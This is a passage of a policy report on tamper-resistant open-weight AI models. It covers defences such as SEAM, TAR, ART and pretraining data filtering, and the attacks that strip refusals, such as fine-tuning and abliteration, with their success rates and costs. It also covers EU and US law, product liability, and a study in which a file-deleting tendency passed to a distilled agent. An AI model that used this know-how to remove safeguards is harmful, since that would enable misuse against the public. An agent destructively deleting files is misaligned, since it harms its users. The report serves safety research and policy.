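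The weakest attack in the harder test did better, raising SEAM's harmfulness score to 12% while leaving general ability almost intact. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% and its general score stays above 30%, so by their standard this attack narrowly succeeded.

An attacker also loses much less to self-destruction than a moped rider does. The rider has to buy a new part, but an attacker who ruins one copy of a model loses only computing time and can try a gentler attack on the original file. The trap therefore has to work against every kind of attack, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone might design an attack to gain a particular harmful ability while preserving the model's other abilities. They tried a few such attacks, including one that trained on harmless tasks at the same time, and report that SEAM withstood them.

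### Attacks that don't train the model

SEAM's trap works only if an attacker moves the weights in the direction that training on harmful examples would. Abliteration doesn't do that, because it involves no training. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration on 8-billion-parameter Llama models that they had protected with SEAM or TAR. The SEAM-protected models complied with 0% to 2% of harmful requests before abliteration and 73% to 96% after it, depending on the set of requests.

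Those figures are again for the best of 96 versions of the edit. But Kuo and colleagues also used separate requests to choose the most promising versions in advance, as an attacker could. A single version chosen this way got compliance with 58% of requests in one set and 84% in another. In the third set it got only 8%, but using five versions raised this to 90%.

TAR held up better, though it's hard to say by how much. On one set of requests, abliteration raised compliance from 5% to 26%. On another, the TAR model complied with 29% of requests before the attack, and the paper gives the rate afterwards as 33% in one place and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same search. Kuo and colleagues also tried writing the first few words of the model's answer for it, which had a much smaller effect on both defences.

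Their remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), applies TAR's idea to abliteration. At each training step, ART abliterates the model, finds the edit that does most to bring back harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights so that these answers become unlikely even after the edit. On a small Gemma model, ART reduced compliance with harmful requests after abliteration from 93% to 49%. However, it also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

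ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, so Kuo and colleagues combined it with TAR on a larger Llama model. The combination was their best result against both kinds of attack, but the model still complied with 43% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 67% after abliteration. ART reduces the effect of one known edit but leaves the knowledge in the weights, where another attack could recover it.

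Other defences have done no better under systematic testing. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models of about 8 billion parameters, then searched for the best settings for each attack. None of the defences reliably resisted the attacks while keeping the model useful. Four, including SDD, barely changed the average harmfulness of the two chat models after malicious attacks. SDD, like SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model's answers. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

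Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. This level of protection could still help a company whose fine-tuning data contains a few harmful examples, but it won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguards.

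### What resistance costs honest users

A defence against tampering has to be judged partly by how well it preserves the model's general abilities, because replacing the weights with random numbers would also make a model tamper-resistant, but useless. The table shows scores on general tests before any attack. The underlying models and tests differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row can be compared.

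| Defence | Test | Undefended | Defended | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Knowledge outside the restricted field | 68% | 57% | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| TAR | General knowledge | 68% | 47% | Kuo and colleagues |
| TAR | Harder general knowledge | about 45% | about 18% | Hossain and colleagues |
| SEAM | Average of four general tests | 52% | 51% | Wang and colleagues |
| SEAM | General knowledge | 68% | 63% | Kuo and colleagues |
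| CTRL and T-Vaccine, on Llama models | Harder general knowledge | 38–46% | 7–9% | Hossain and colleagues |

Outside testers found larger losses than the developers of TAR and SEAM did. This may be partly because Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both, perhaps with less suitable settings. But Hossain and colleagues tested a TAR model that its developers had released, and only 8 points of its 27-point loss came from not answering in the requested format. Developers of commercial models would be unlikely to accept such a loss, particularly for a defence that a determined attacker can remove.

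Many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them, so a defence also needs to leave lawful fine-tuning possible. TAR's formula rewards the model for keeping its existing abilities, but not for remaining easy to train on new harmless tasks. In tests by SEAM's developers, a model trained with SEAM matched the ordinary model after fine-tuning at judging the tone of film reviews and sorting news stories, and was slightly worse at arithmetic problems (17% against 19%).

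Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on 2,000 requests that sound dangerous but aren't. This didn't trigger the trap, and the model refused fewer safe requests afterwards. A harder case would be a hospital training a model on toxicology, because the lawful examples contain much of the same knowledge as the harmful ones. SEAM can only distinguish lawful from harmful training by how the examples change the weights, and here both kinds might change them in nearly the same way.

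### Leaving the knowledge out

Defences added after pretraining have to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative of keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, some of them on data without most of the texts that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

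The researchers first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. A simple search then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents were not flagged and were kept without further checks. The stricter version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless, which roughly halved the number discarded from that phase. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

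The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked them by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. They showed no loss of general ability outside biology.

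The filtered models were also unaffected by fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles. By contrast, harmless texts could undo TAR, and circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's activations on dangerous topics, failed quickly in the same test. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing subject instead of uncovering it.

The evidence is good but depends on multiple-choice questions, which can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard biology test, which TAR's developers had used. They removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options together.

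O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers still familiarised the models with biology, which helped the models guess.

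### Where filtering stops working

Filtering a fact out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using it when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, as it might if the model could search the web. Adding circuit breaking prevented this unless an attacker also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

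This may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. But experts are better than beginners at finding and using papers, and expert models might be too. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody seems to have tested this directly on large models.

Filtering also works better for knowledge than for general skills and tendencies. A developer can find and remove the small set of documents that contain facts about a virus, but a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to go along with bad requests from almost any text. Other researchers removed toxic material from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with harmful behaviour to avoid it.

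Hacking ability is particularly hard to limit because attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, and both rely on ordinary programming. This overlap complicates Moonshot's attempt to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

Even in biology, filtering has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues, whose March 2026 review shares its first two authors with *Deep Ignorance*, cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced knowledge of dangerous biology. They also report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they chose it, so it's hard to tell whether a failure comes from the method or from a filter that missed too much. More capable models might need stricter filters, since they learn more from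 each document and may be able to infer missing facts from harmless ones.

Filtering also hinders lawful users. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their filter also removed many harmless documents. A vaccine researcher who wants the missing biology has to add it back by the same means as an attacker. A company that hosts a filtered model can give trusted customers access to a separate database of sensitive papers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot check who is using it.

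### Resistance to whom, and for how long?

Safe makers describe resistance more precisely. Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Because the rating specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time, a buyer can decide whether the safe is secure enough for a jewellery shop. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" without such details is almost meaningless, because enough retraining will defeat any safeguard.

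The number of fine-tuning steps is only part of such a budget. In SEAM's standard test, each step used four harmful examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or up to about 33,000 tokens. A useful claim would also include the amount and quality of the data, the methods allowed, the number of attempts and how much ability the attacked model must keep. TAR looked strong with one attempt at each setting but weak with five. SEAM's results against fine-tuning did not show whether it could resist abliteration.

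Someone other than the developer should also measure a model's resistance to modification. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outsiders tested defences added after pretraining, the best held for only several hundred training steps.

Even the larger attacks cost little money. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts their likely cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more at very little extra cost. OpenAI assumed a far richer attacker when it tested gpt-oss.

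Attackers may find good data harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues could use an existing collection of papers, but its creators had spent over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble something similar. Dangerous material would be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in that set. But an attacker can copy a dataset as easily as a model, so the cost would protect later models only until someone shared the data.

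It's unclear how these budgets would change for the largest models, which have hundreds of times as many parameters as those in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Each step of fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, which favours the defender. But a larger model may also need fewer steps to learn the missing material, and according to the forum post, there was no known rigorous study of how that number changes with size.

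## What the law asks of those who release, host and modify weights

Determined users can still remove any refusals that developers train into an open-weight model, so a law requiring permanent safeguards would in effect ban the release of capable open-weight models. The European Union has a weaker requirement: developers of the most capable models must judge before release whether the risk is acceptable, taking into account that users may remove the safeguards. American law requires less of developers, and neither legal system generally forbids users from removing a model's safeguards.

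### Developers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company or person that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Offering the weights for download counts as putting the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers that use a free and open-source licence can skip much of the paperwork unless their model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The Commission can also designate equally capable models as having systemic risk.

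CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) puts these at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

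The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of that pressure. Developers who sign must therefore assess whether users could foreseeably remove the safeguards, treat this weakness as a possible source of systemic risk, and leave a safety margin in case someone disables them. They must also test the model using methods such as fine-tuning, at the skill level of the people likely to misuse it. Together these commitments come close to the worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

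The Code doesn't specify how hard safeguards should be to remove. A developer can release weights even if anyone could remove the refusals in minutes, as long as the stripped model would still be acceptably safe. Otherwise, the developer may have to keep the weights private, at least at first. This seems a better rule than the early moped directive's detailed list of parts, which makers could follow exactly without making tampering hard. But each developer proposes its own thresholds for acceptable risk, so the rule will be only as strict as the EU's AI Office, which receives the developers' reports.

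Some of the Code's other measures suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. It lists withdrawing or recalling a model as a response to unacceptable risk, but a developer can't recall downloaded weights. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, which for open weights mostly means watching forums, software repositories and known malware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the Code acknowledges this difficulty and places more emphasis on what developers do before release.

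Meta, one of the largest American developers of open-weight models, refused to sign the Code of Practice, saying that it restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI and the French developer Mistral as signatories, but not Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. If a developer excludes Europe from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

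### California and Congress

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt with modified models more directly than the EU does. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train, and their "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent either from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Someone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on fine-tuning became the developer of the new version. The original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned versions that fell below either threshold, which would include those produced by every attack in the fine-tuning research described earlier.

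SB 1047 also would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they still controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law doesn't require them to make safeguards hard to remove. They must also report certain incidents to the state, including unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. This requirement is poorly suited to open-weight models, because someone who modifies a model under its licence is presumably authorised to do so.

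The federal government reviews some advanced models before release, under a nominally voluntary programme. Little about the programme is public, but MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it apparently leaves out open weights. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies.

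Congress hasn't passed a law on the subject. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main duties largely mirrored those in state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had also proposed Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) by the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced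 model.

A power to block release matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a company can withdraw a hosted model if a danger emerges later. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help the victim of an AI agent that went wrong, but perhaps not the victim of a criminal who removed a model's safeguards, since the model did what the criminal intended.

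Another bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). No developer can do this to weights on someone else's computer. The duty could therefore amount to a ban on releasing the weights of the most powerful models, unless Congress limited it to copies the developer controls, as California's legislature did.

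### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

European law can also treat a person who modifies a model as the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this test easier to apply, the Commission counts a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute can instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model has systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

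Fine-tuning attacks fall far below this line. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens needs 6 × 100 billion × 16.7 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. The presumption of systemic risk begins at that level. Suppose an attacker removes this model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each. The table compares this attack with a much heavier one, which uses as much text as O'Brien and colleagues did when they tried to teach biology to their filtered models.

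| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.7 trillion | 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Threshold for a new provider | 5.6 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Heavy attack to add knowledge | 305 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% |
| Attack to remove refusals | 500,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000003% |

The attacker would have to use about 11 million times as much compute to reach the threshold. Even the heavy attack falls short by a factor of 18,000. Abliteration involves no training, so the threshold can hardly apply to it.

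The Commission set the compute threshold this high to spare businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. But removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, so a modifier can do it without reaching the threshold. Euro 7, by contrast, defines tampering by its result, so an owner who disables an emission control in five minutes has still tampered with the vehicle.

Endal and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, note that the AI Office has acknowledged this limitation. They also stress that the threshold is only indicative, so a small change could in principle still count. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that it should count. They would keep the compute threshold but add a short structured check for major new risks. Under their test, changing the weights to remove refusals would typically make someone a provider. This would close the gap, but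 every company that fine-tunes a model would have to do the check.

For now, according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when their modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also don't specify whether several small modifications by the same company count together. The law firm advises companies to keep a running total.

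A modifier who became the provider of a model with systemic risk would take on all the original developer's duties, including notifying the Commission. Few people who publish models with the safeguards removed could meet those duties.

Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) summarises an American bill that would require companies that significantly change a model to make their own disclosures instead of relying on the original developer's. However, the bill exempts fully open-source models.

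### What hosts must do, and what they choose to do

Uploading a model to a site such as Hugging Face doesn't make the site its provider under the EU's AI Act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts must let people report illegal content and can become liable if they know about it and leave it up, but they don't have to search for it. This gives regulators little power over models whose refusals have been removed, because such models aren't generally illegal. In the United States, Section 230 gives hosts broad protection from civil claims over what users post, as the eBay ruling on defeat devices showed, but it doesn't protect them from federal criminal charges.

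Lawmakers have been stricter about sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on May 19, 2025 (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2025), makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement doesn't extend to the model that produced the image.

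In February 2025 the British government's Crime and Policing Bill proposed making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The offence works much like the American ban on defeat devices, because it depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. It would therefore ban a version of an image model fine-tuned on abuse images, but not the general model. That December the government also announced plans to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

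In most places, hosts' own policies currently go further than their legal duties. Hugging Face had no clear legal obligation to take down the stripped version of GLM-5.3. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. One site's policy can't prevent users from moving banned models to another host.

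MacCarthy thinks the law could do more. People who want to use a very large model need somewhere to download it and usually have to rent servers to run it, and an American ban could apply to Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would work best against the largest models, which few people can run at home. It would have much less effect on small models already stored on thousands of private computers, or on hosts and cloud companies abroad. MacCarthy acknowledges the problem with foreign hosts and proposes cooperation with China.

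### Who pays when the user removed the safety feature

If someone uses a model stripped of its safeguards to hurt people, the victims may want to sue its developer. American courts have decided many similar cases about machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old worker in New York had his hand crushed in a plastic-moulding machine. The manufacturer had fitted a safety gate that kept hands away from the moulds, but the worker's employer had cut a hole in it to let strings of plastic beads through. The jury heard evidence that the manufacturer should have known its gate got in the way of this work, and found the manufacturer partly liable.

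New York's highest court reversed the verdict. It held that a manufacturer isn't responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature and this causes the injury, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The court reasoned that manufacturers must sell a safe product but can't be expected to monitor what every buyer does with it. A developer could make the same argument if a user had removed its model's refusals. Most of the harms people fear from such modified models would also involve a deliberate crime by the user, which gives the developer another defence.

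Later decisions narrowed this protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), an employer had removed the overhead guard from a forklift. The same court let the claim go ahead because there was evidence that the manufacturer had purposely made the guard removable. A plaintiff could similarly argue that an AI developer released its model expecting people to modify it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger of such a modification even when it isn't liable for the design.

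*Hoover v. New Holland* (2014) may be the most relevant case for AI. A teenager lost an arm in a post-hole digger after its owner had removed the plastic safety shield, which had broken through use. The court upheld the verdict against the company because the jury could find that the shield had been too weak to last. AI safeguards can also fail in normal use, when someone fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. A school that unknowingly weakened a tutoring model's safeguards this way would have a better claim against the developer than a person harmed by a model whose safeguards someone had removed on purpose.

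Other states are less protective of manufacturers. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, in which the court said that a product can be defective if its design fails to guard against a foreseeable misuse. American courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but the case concerned a finished app, not a file of weights.

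### The new European liability rules

The EU has settled more of this by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has yet applied it. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It explicitly covers software, and Hacker and Holweg read it as covering AI models too.

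Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available to others also becomes a manufacturer. The new manufacturer isn't liable for defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. The original manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. For stripped models, this would shift much of the liability to whoever published the modified version.

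However, that depends on what counts as a "substantial" modification. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the same meaning as in the AI Act, so that a new provider is also a new manufacturer. If courts accepted this but measured modifications by the Commission's compute threshold, almost nobody who strips a model's safeguards would count as a new manufacturer, whereas most would under Hacker and Holweg's own test.

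The original developer could still be liable if the model was already defective. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party's act also contributed to the harm, and its preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. A victim could argue that refusals anyone can remove in minutes are a similar weakness. The developer would answer that no one knows how to make refusals that last, and the directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That excuse fits badly here, because researchers have known about this weakness since 2023. A more promising defence is that the public can't reasonably expect a safeguard that no developer can provide.

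The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists, apparently including those who publish models stripped of their safeguards for free. A court might well consider it commercial activity when a company gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. A business that builds free software into its own product is liable for defects in that product.

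The directive also covers only certain types of harm, namely death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover damage to someone's reputation or privacy, so the victim of a sexual deepfake would often have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof that the defendant was at fault.

### The case for each side

Hacker and Holweg defend duties on developers on the economic ground that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the developer doesn't test a model and add safeguards before release, thousands of companies would have to do that work separately, often with less information. MacCarthy adds that the fact that safeguards can be removed is no reason to leave them out, and that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

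MacCarthy also correctly argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. But the company that hosts a closed model can still intervene. The economic argument supports a duty to assess the risk and sometimes withhold the weights better than it supports a duty to make refusals tamper-proof, because a developer can cheaply test what a model could do without its safeguards but can't cheaply make them permanent.

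Opponents of SB 1047 argued for regulating users. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google Brain, Google's AI research group, argued that the law should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker can't control whether it goes into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would hold original developers responsible for misuse they couldn't predict. Li warned that this would hurt universities and small companies, which depend on open models. Dries Buytaert's principle that responsibility should follow control leads to a similar conclusion.

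Ng's comparison is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse. It is weaker for a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, because the developer can foresee that misuse and test for it before release. Punishing users also depends on finding them. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it, and someone who strips a model's safeguards at home leaves even less evidence. People who publish stripped models are easier to find, since they need a host and an audience, but lawmakers have barely begun to regulate them except where sexual images are involved.

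## What the cases share, and which lessons carry over to model weights

The table compares the restricted products with open-weight models. Its tampering figures come from very different kinds of counts, so they give a rough idea of the size of each problem but can't show which law worked best.

| Case | Who bears the duty | Lock | Cost of each modification | Can people copy a break? | Where officials can inspect | Measured tampering | Evidence |
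|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mopeds in Europe | Makers | Restrictor in the intake, transmission or control unit | From removing a screw to paying a dealer | Mostly no | Roadside checks | About 25–50% in traffic | Poor, with no baseline |
| US petrol cars, to about 1990 | Makers and the trade | Narrow filler neck, sealed screws | A funnel or a plain pipe | No | Inspection stations and roadside | About 20% with a control removed or disabled | Fairly good, from repeated inspections |
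| US diesel pickups | Makers, sellers and owners | Software that detects missing parts | Pipes and a tune for each truck | The tune, but not the pipes | State inspections, where they exist | 9% confirmed, 15% estimated | Fair, from sales records |
| Trucks in Europe | Makers and the trade | Software locks and sensor checks | About €150–900 | The software, but not the fitting | Roadside checks | 3.8% with emulators in Britain, estimates up to 10% | Fair, but misses reprogramming |
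| Wi-Fi routers in the US | Makers | Signature check on firmware | A download, if the lock allows it | Yes | After complaints of interference | No count | None |
| DJI drones | Nobody, as the lock was voluntary | Map of no-fly zones | A modified app | Yes | Remote ID signals | No count | None |
| Open-weight models | Developers, mainly to assess risk | Refusal training | A download, once one person has done the work | Yes, with the whole product | Hosting sites | Over 6,500 stripped models on one site | Good on ease of removal, poor on use and harm |

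The figure for stripped models comes from Stokel-Walker, who counted models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels such as "uncensored".

Nobody measured tampering the same way before and after a design duty took effect in any of these cases. The clearest declines, in misuse of leaded petrol and adjustment of carburettors, followed changes in fuel and engines. How much a lock deters people also depends on who bears the burden of breaking it, and models differ sharply from mopeds in this respect.

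### Who pays to break the lock

A moped rider has a reason to tamper if the gain is greater than the cost. The gain includes extra speed and cheaper insurance, and the cost includes parts, labour and the risk of a fine. The share of modified mopeds is then the share of riders whose gain is greater than their cost. A better lock raises the cost for every rider.

With a released model, one attacker spends C to strip the safeguards and N people use the result, so the cost per user is C/N. If several attackers could do this, everyone else can use the version that cost the least to make, so C is the lowest cost among them.

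C can be small even for a very capable model. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by Yong and colleagues in April 2026. An expert cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, and the model kept nearly all its abilities. If the expert's time is worth $100 an hour, C is about $1,500, or 15 cents each for 10,000 users.

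Engine tunes fall between mopeds and models, because a tuner breaks the lock once but someone still has to install the software in each vehicle. In the following example, each product has 100,000 potential tamperers, whose gains are spread evenly between $0 and $400. Only the cost for the model is based on a real case. The last two columns show what happens if the maker triples the cost of breaking the lock.

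| Product | Cost of tampering | Share who tamper | Cost with the better lock | Share who tamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moped | $100 each | 75% | $300 each | 25% |
| Engine tune | $100,000 once, plus $100 each | 75% | $300,000 once, plus $100 each | 74% |
| AI model | $1,500 once | over 99.9% | $4,500 once | over 99.9% |

The better lock stops two-thirds of the moped riders who would have tampered, but hardly anyone else. The tuner could earn at most about $5.6 million from these customers after paying for installation, so the maker would have to raise the cost of breaking the lock above that amount to put the tuner out of business. For the model, the threshold is $10 million, the revenue from charging 50,000 people $200 each.

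In practice, a seller of stripped weights would earn far less than that, because the first buyer can give the file away. Makers of diesel tunes solved this by locking each copy to one truck. A company can solve it by keeping the stripped weights on its own servers and selling access, as Abliteration.ai does for $20 a month (Mills, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, 2026). At that price, 75 subscribers would cover the $1,500 with their first month's payments, although the company also has to pay for servers.

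Users who run a very large model themselves have a similar expense. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the trade site Forkast, and few people own a machine that can run them. This makes the largest models a little more like engine tunes, since each use costs something. But lawful users bear the same expense, and it does nothing to protect the safeguards.

Many people who strip safeguards from models aren't trying to earn money. Suppose 1,000 people could strip a model's safeguards, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes a stripped model is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. Better tamper protection that cuts each person's chance to 0.1% still leaves a 63% chance that someone publishes one. Among 1,000 moped riders, the same improvement would reduce the expected number of modified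 mopeds from ten to one.

### When partial success is worth having

Some harms grow with the number of people who misuse a model. If 2,000 people use models stripped of their safeguards for fraud and each steals $5,000, victims lose $10 million. An obstacle that deters 30% of the fraudsters saves victims $3 million, even though the other 1,400 continue. Likewise, each person who gives up on making sexual deepfakes leaves fewer victims. Modest obstacles, such as removing a model from the most popular site, can therefore be worthwhile.

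Other harms need only one capable user, such as someone who builds a biological weapon. If each of N users has an independent chance p of causing such a disaster, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With p at one in a million and 5 million users, the risk is 99.3%. Deterring 30% of users lowers it only to 97%. With 100,000 users, deterring 30% lowers the risk from 9.5% to 6.8%, a cut of nearly 30%. Friction is therefore most useful against rare disasters when the risk is already small.

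This calculation also assumes that friction deters dangerous users as often as harmless ones. That is probably too optimistic, because someone planning mass murder will tolerate more inconvenience than someone who is merely curious. But a person with the skill to strip a model's safeguards may need its help less. The important measure is uplift, which CTC at West Point defines as the difference between what someone could learn from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. A stripped model provides no uplift if its answers are confident but nonsensical.

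A design duty that halved tampering would clearly work for mopeds, because half as many riders would be going too fast. Halving tampering with models could work against fraud and still do almost nothing about biological weapons.

### Limits in the design and limits added later

Refusal training is like a throttle stop on a moped, while filtering the pretraining data is like fitting a smaller engine. The lesson that built-in limits last longer carries over fairly well to model weights, since filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with defences added afterwards.

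It carries over less well to behaviour or, according to Casper and colleagues, to niche scientific topics. An experiment by Dang, Xie and Younis, which Nexairi also describes, suggests one reason behaviour is hard to filter out. They gave an AI agent a strong tendency to delete files, then trained a second model on records of the agent's work, a method called distillation. They used only records of safe, unrelated tasks and removed every word connected with deletion. In the main test, the second model still deleted files 100% of the time, compared with 5% for a control. The tendency must have been in the pattern of the first agent's actions, where a word filter can't find it.

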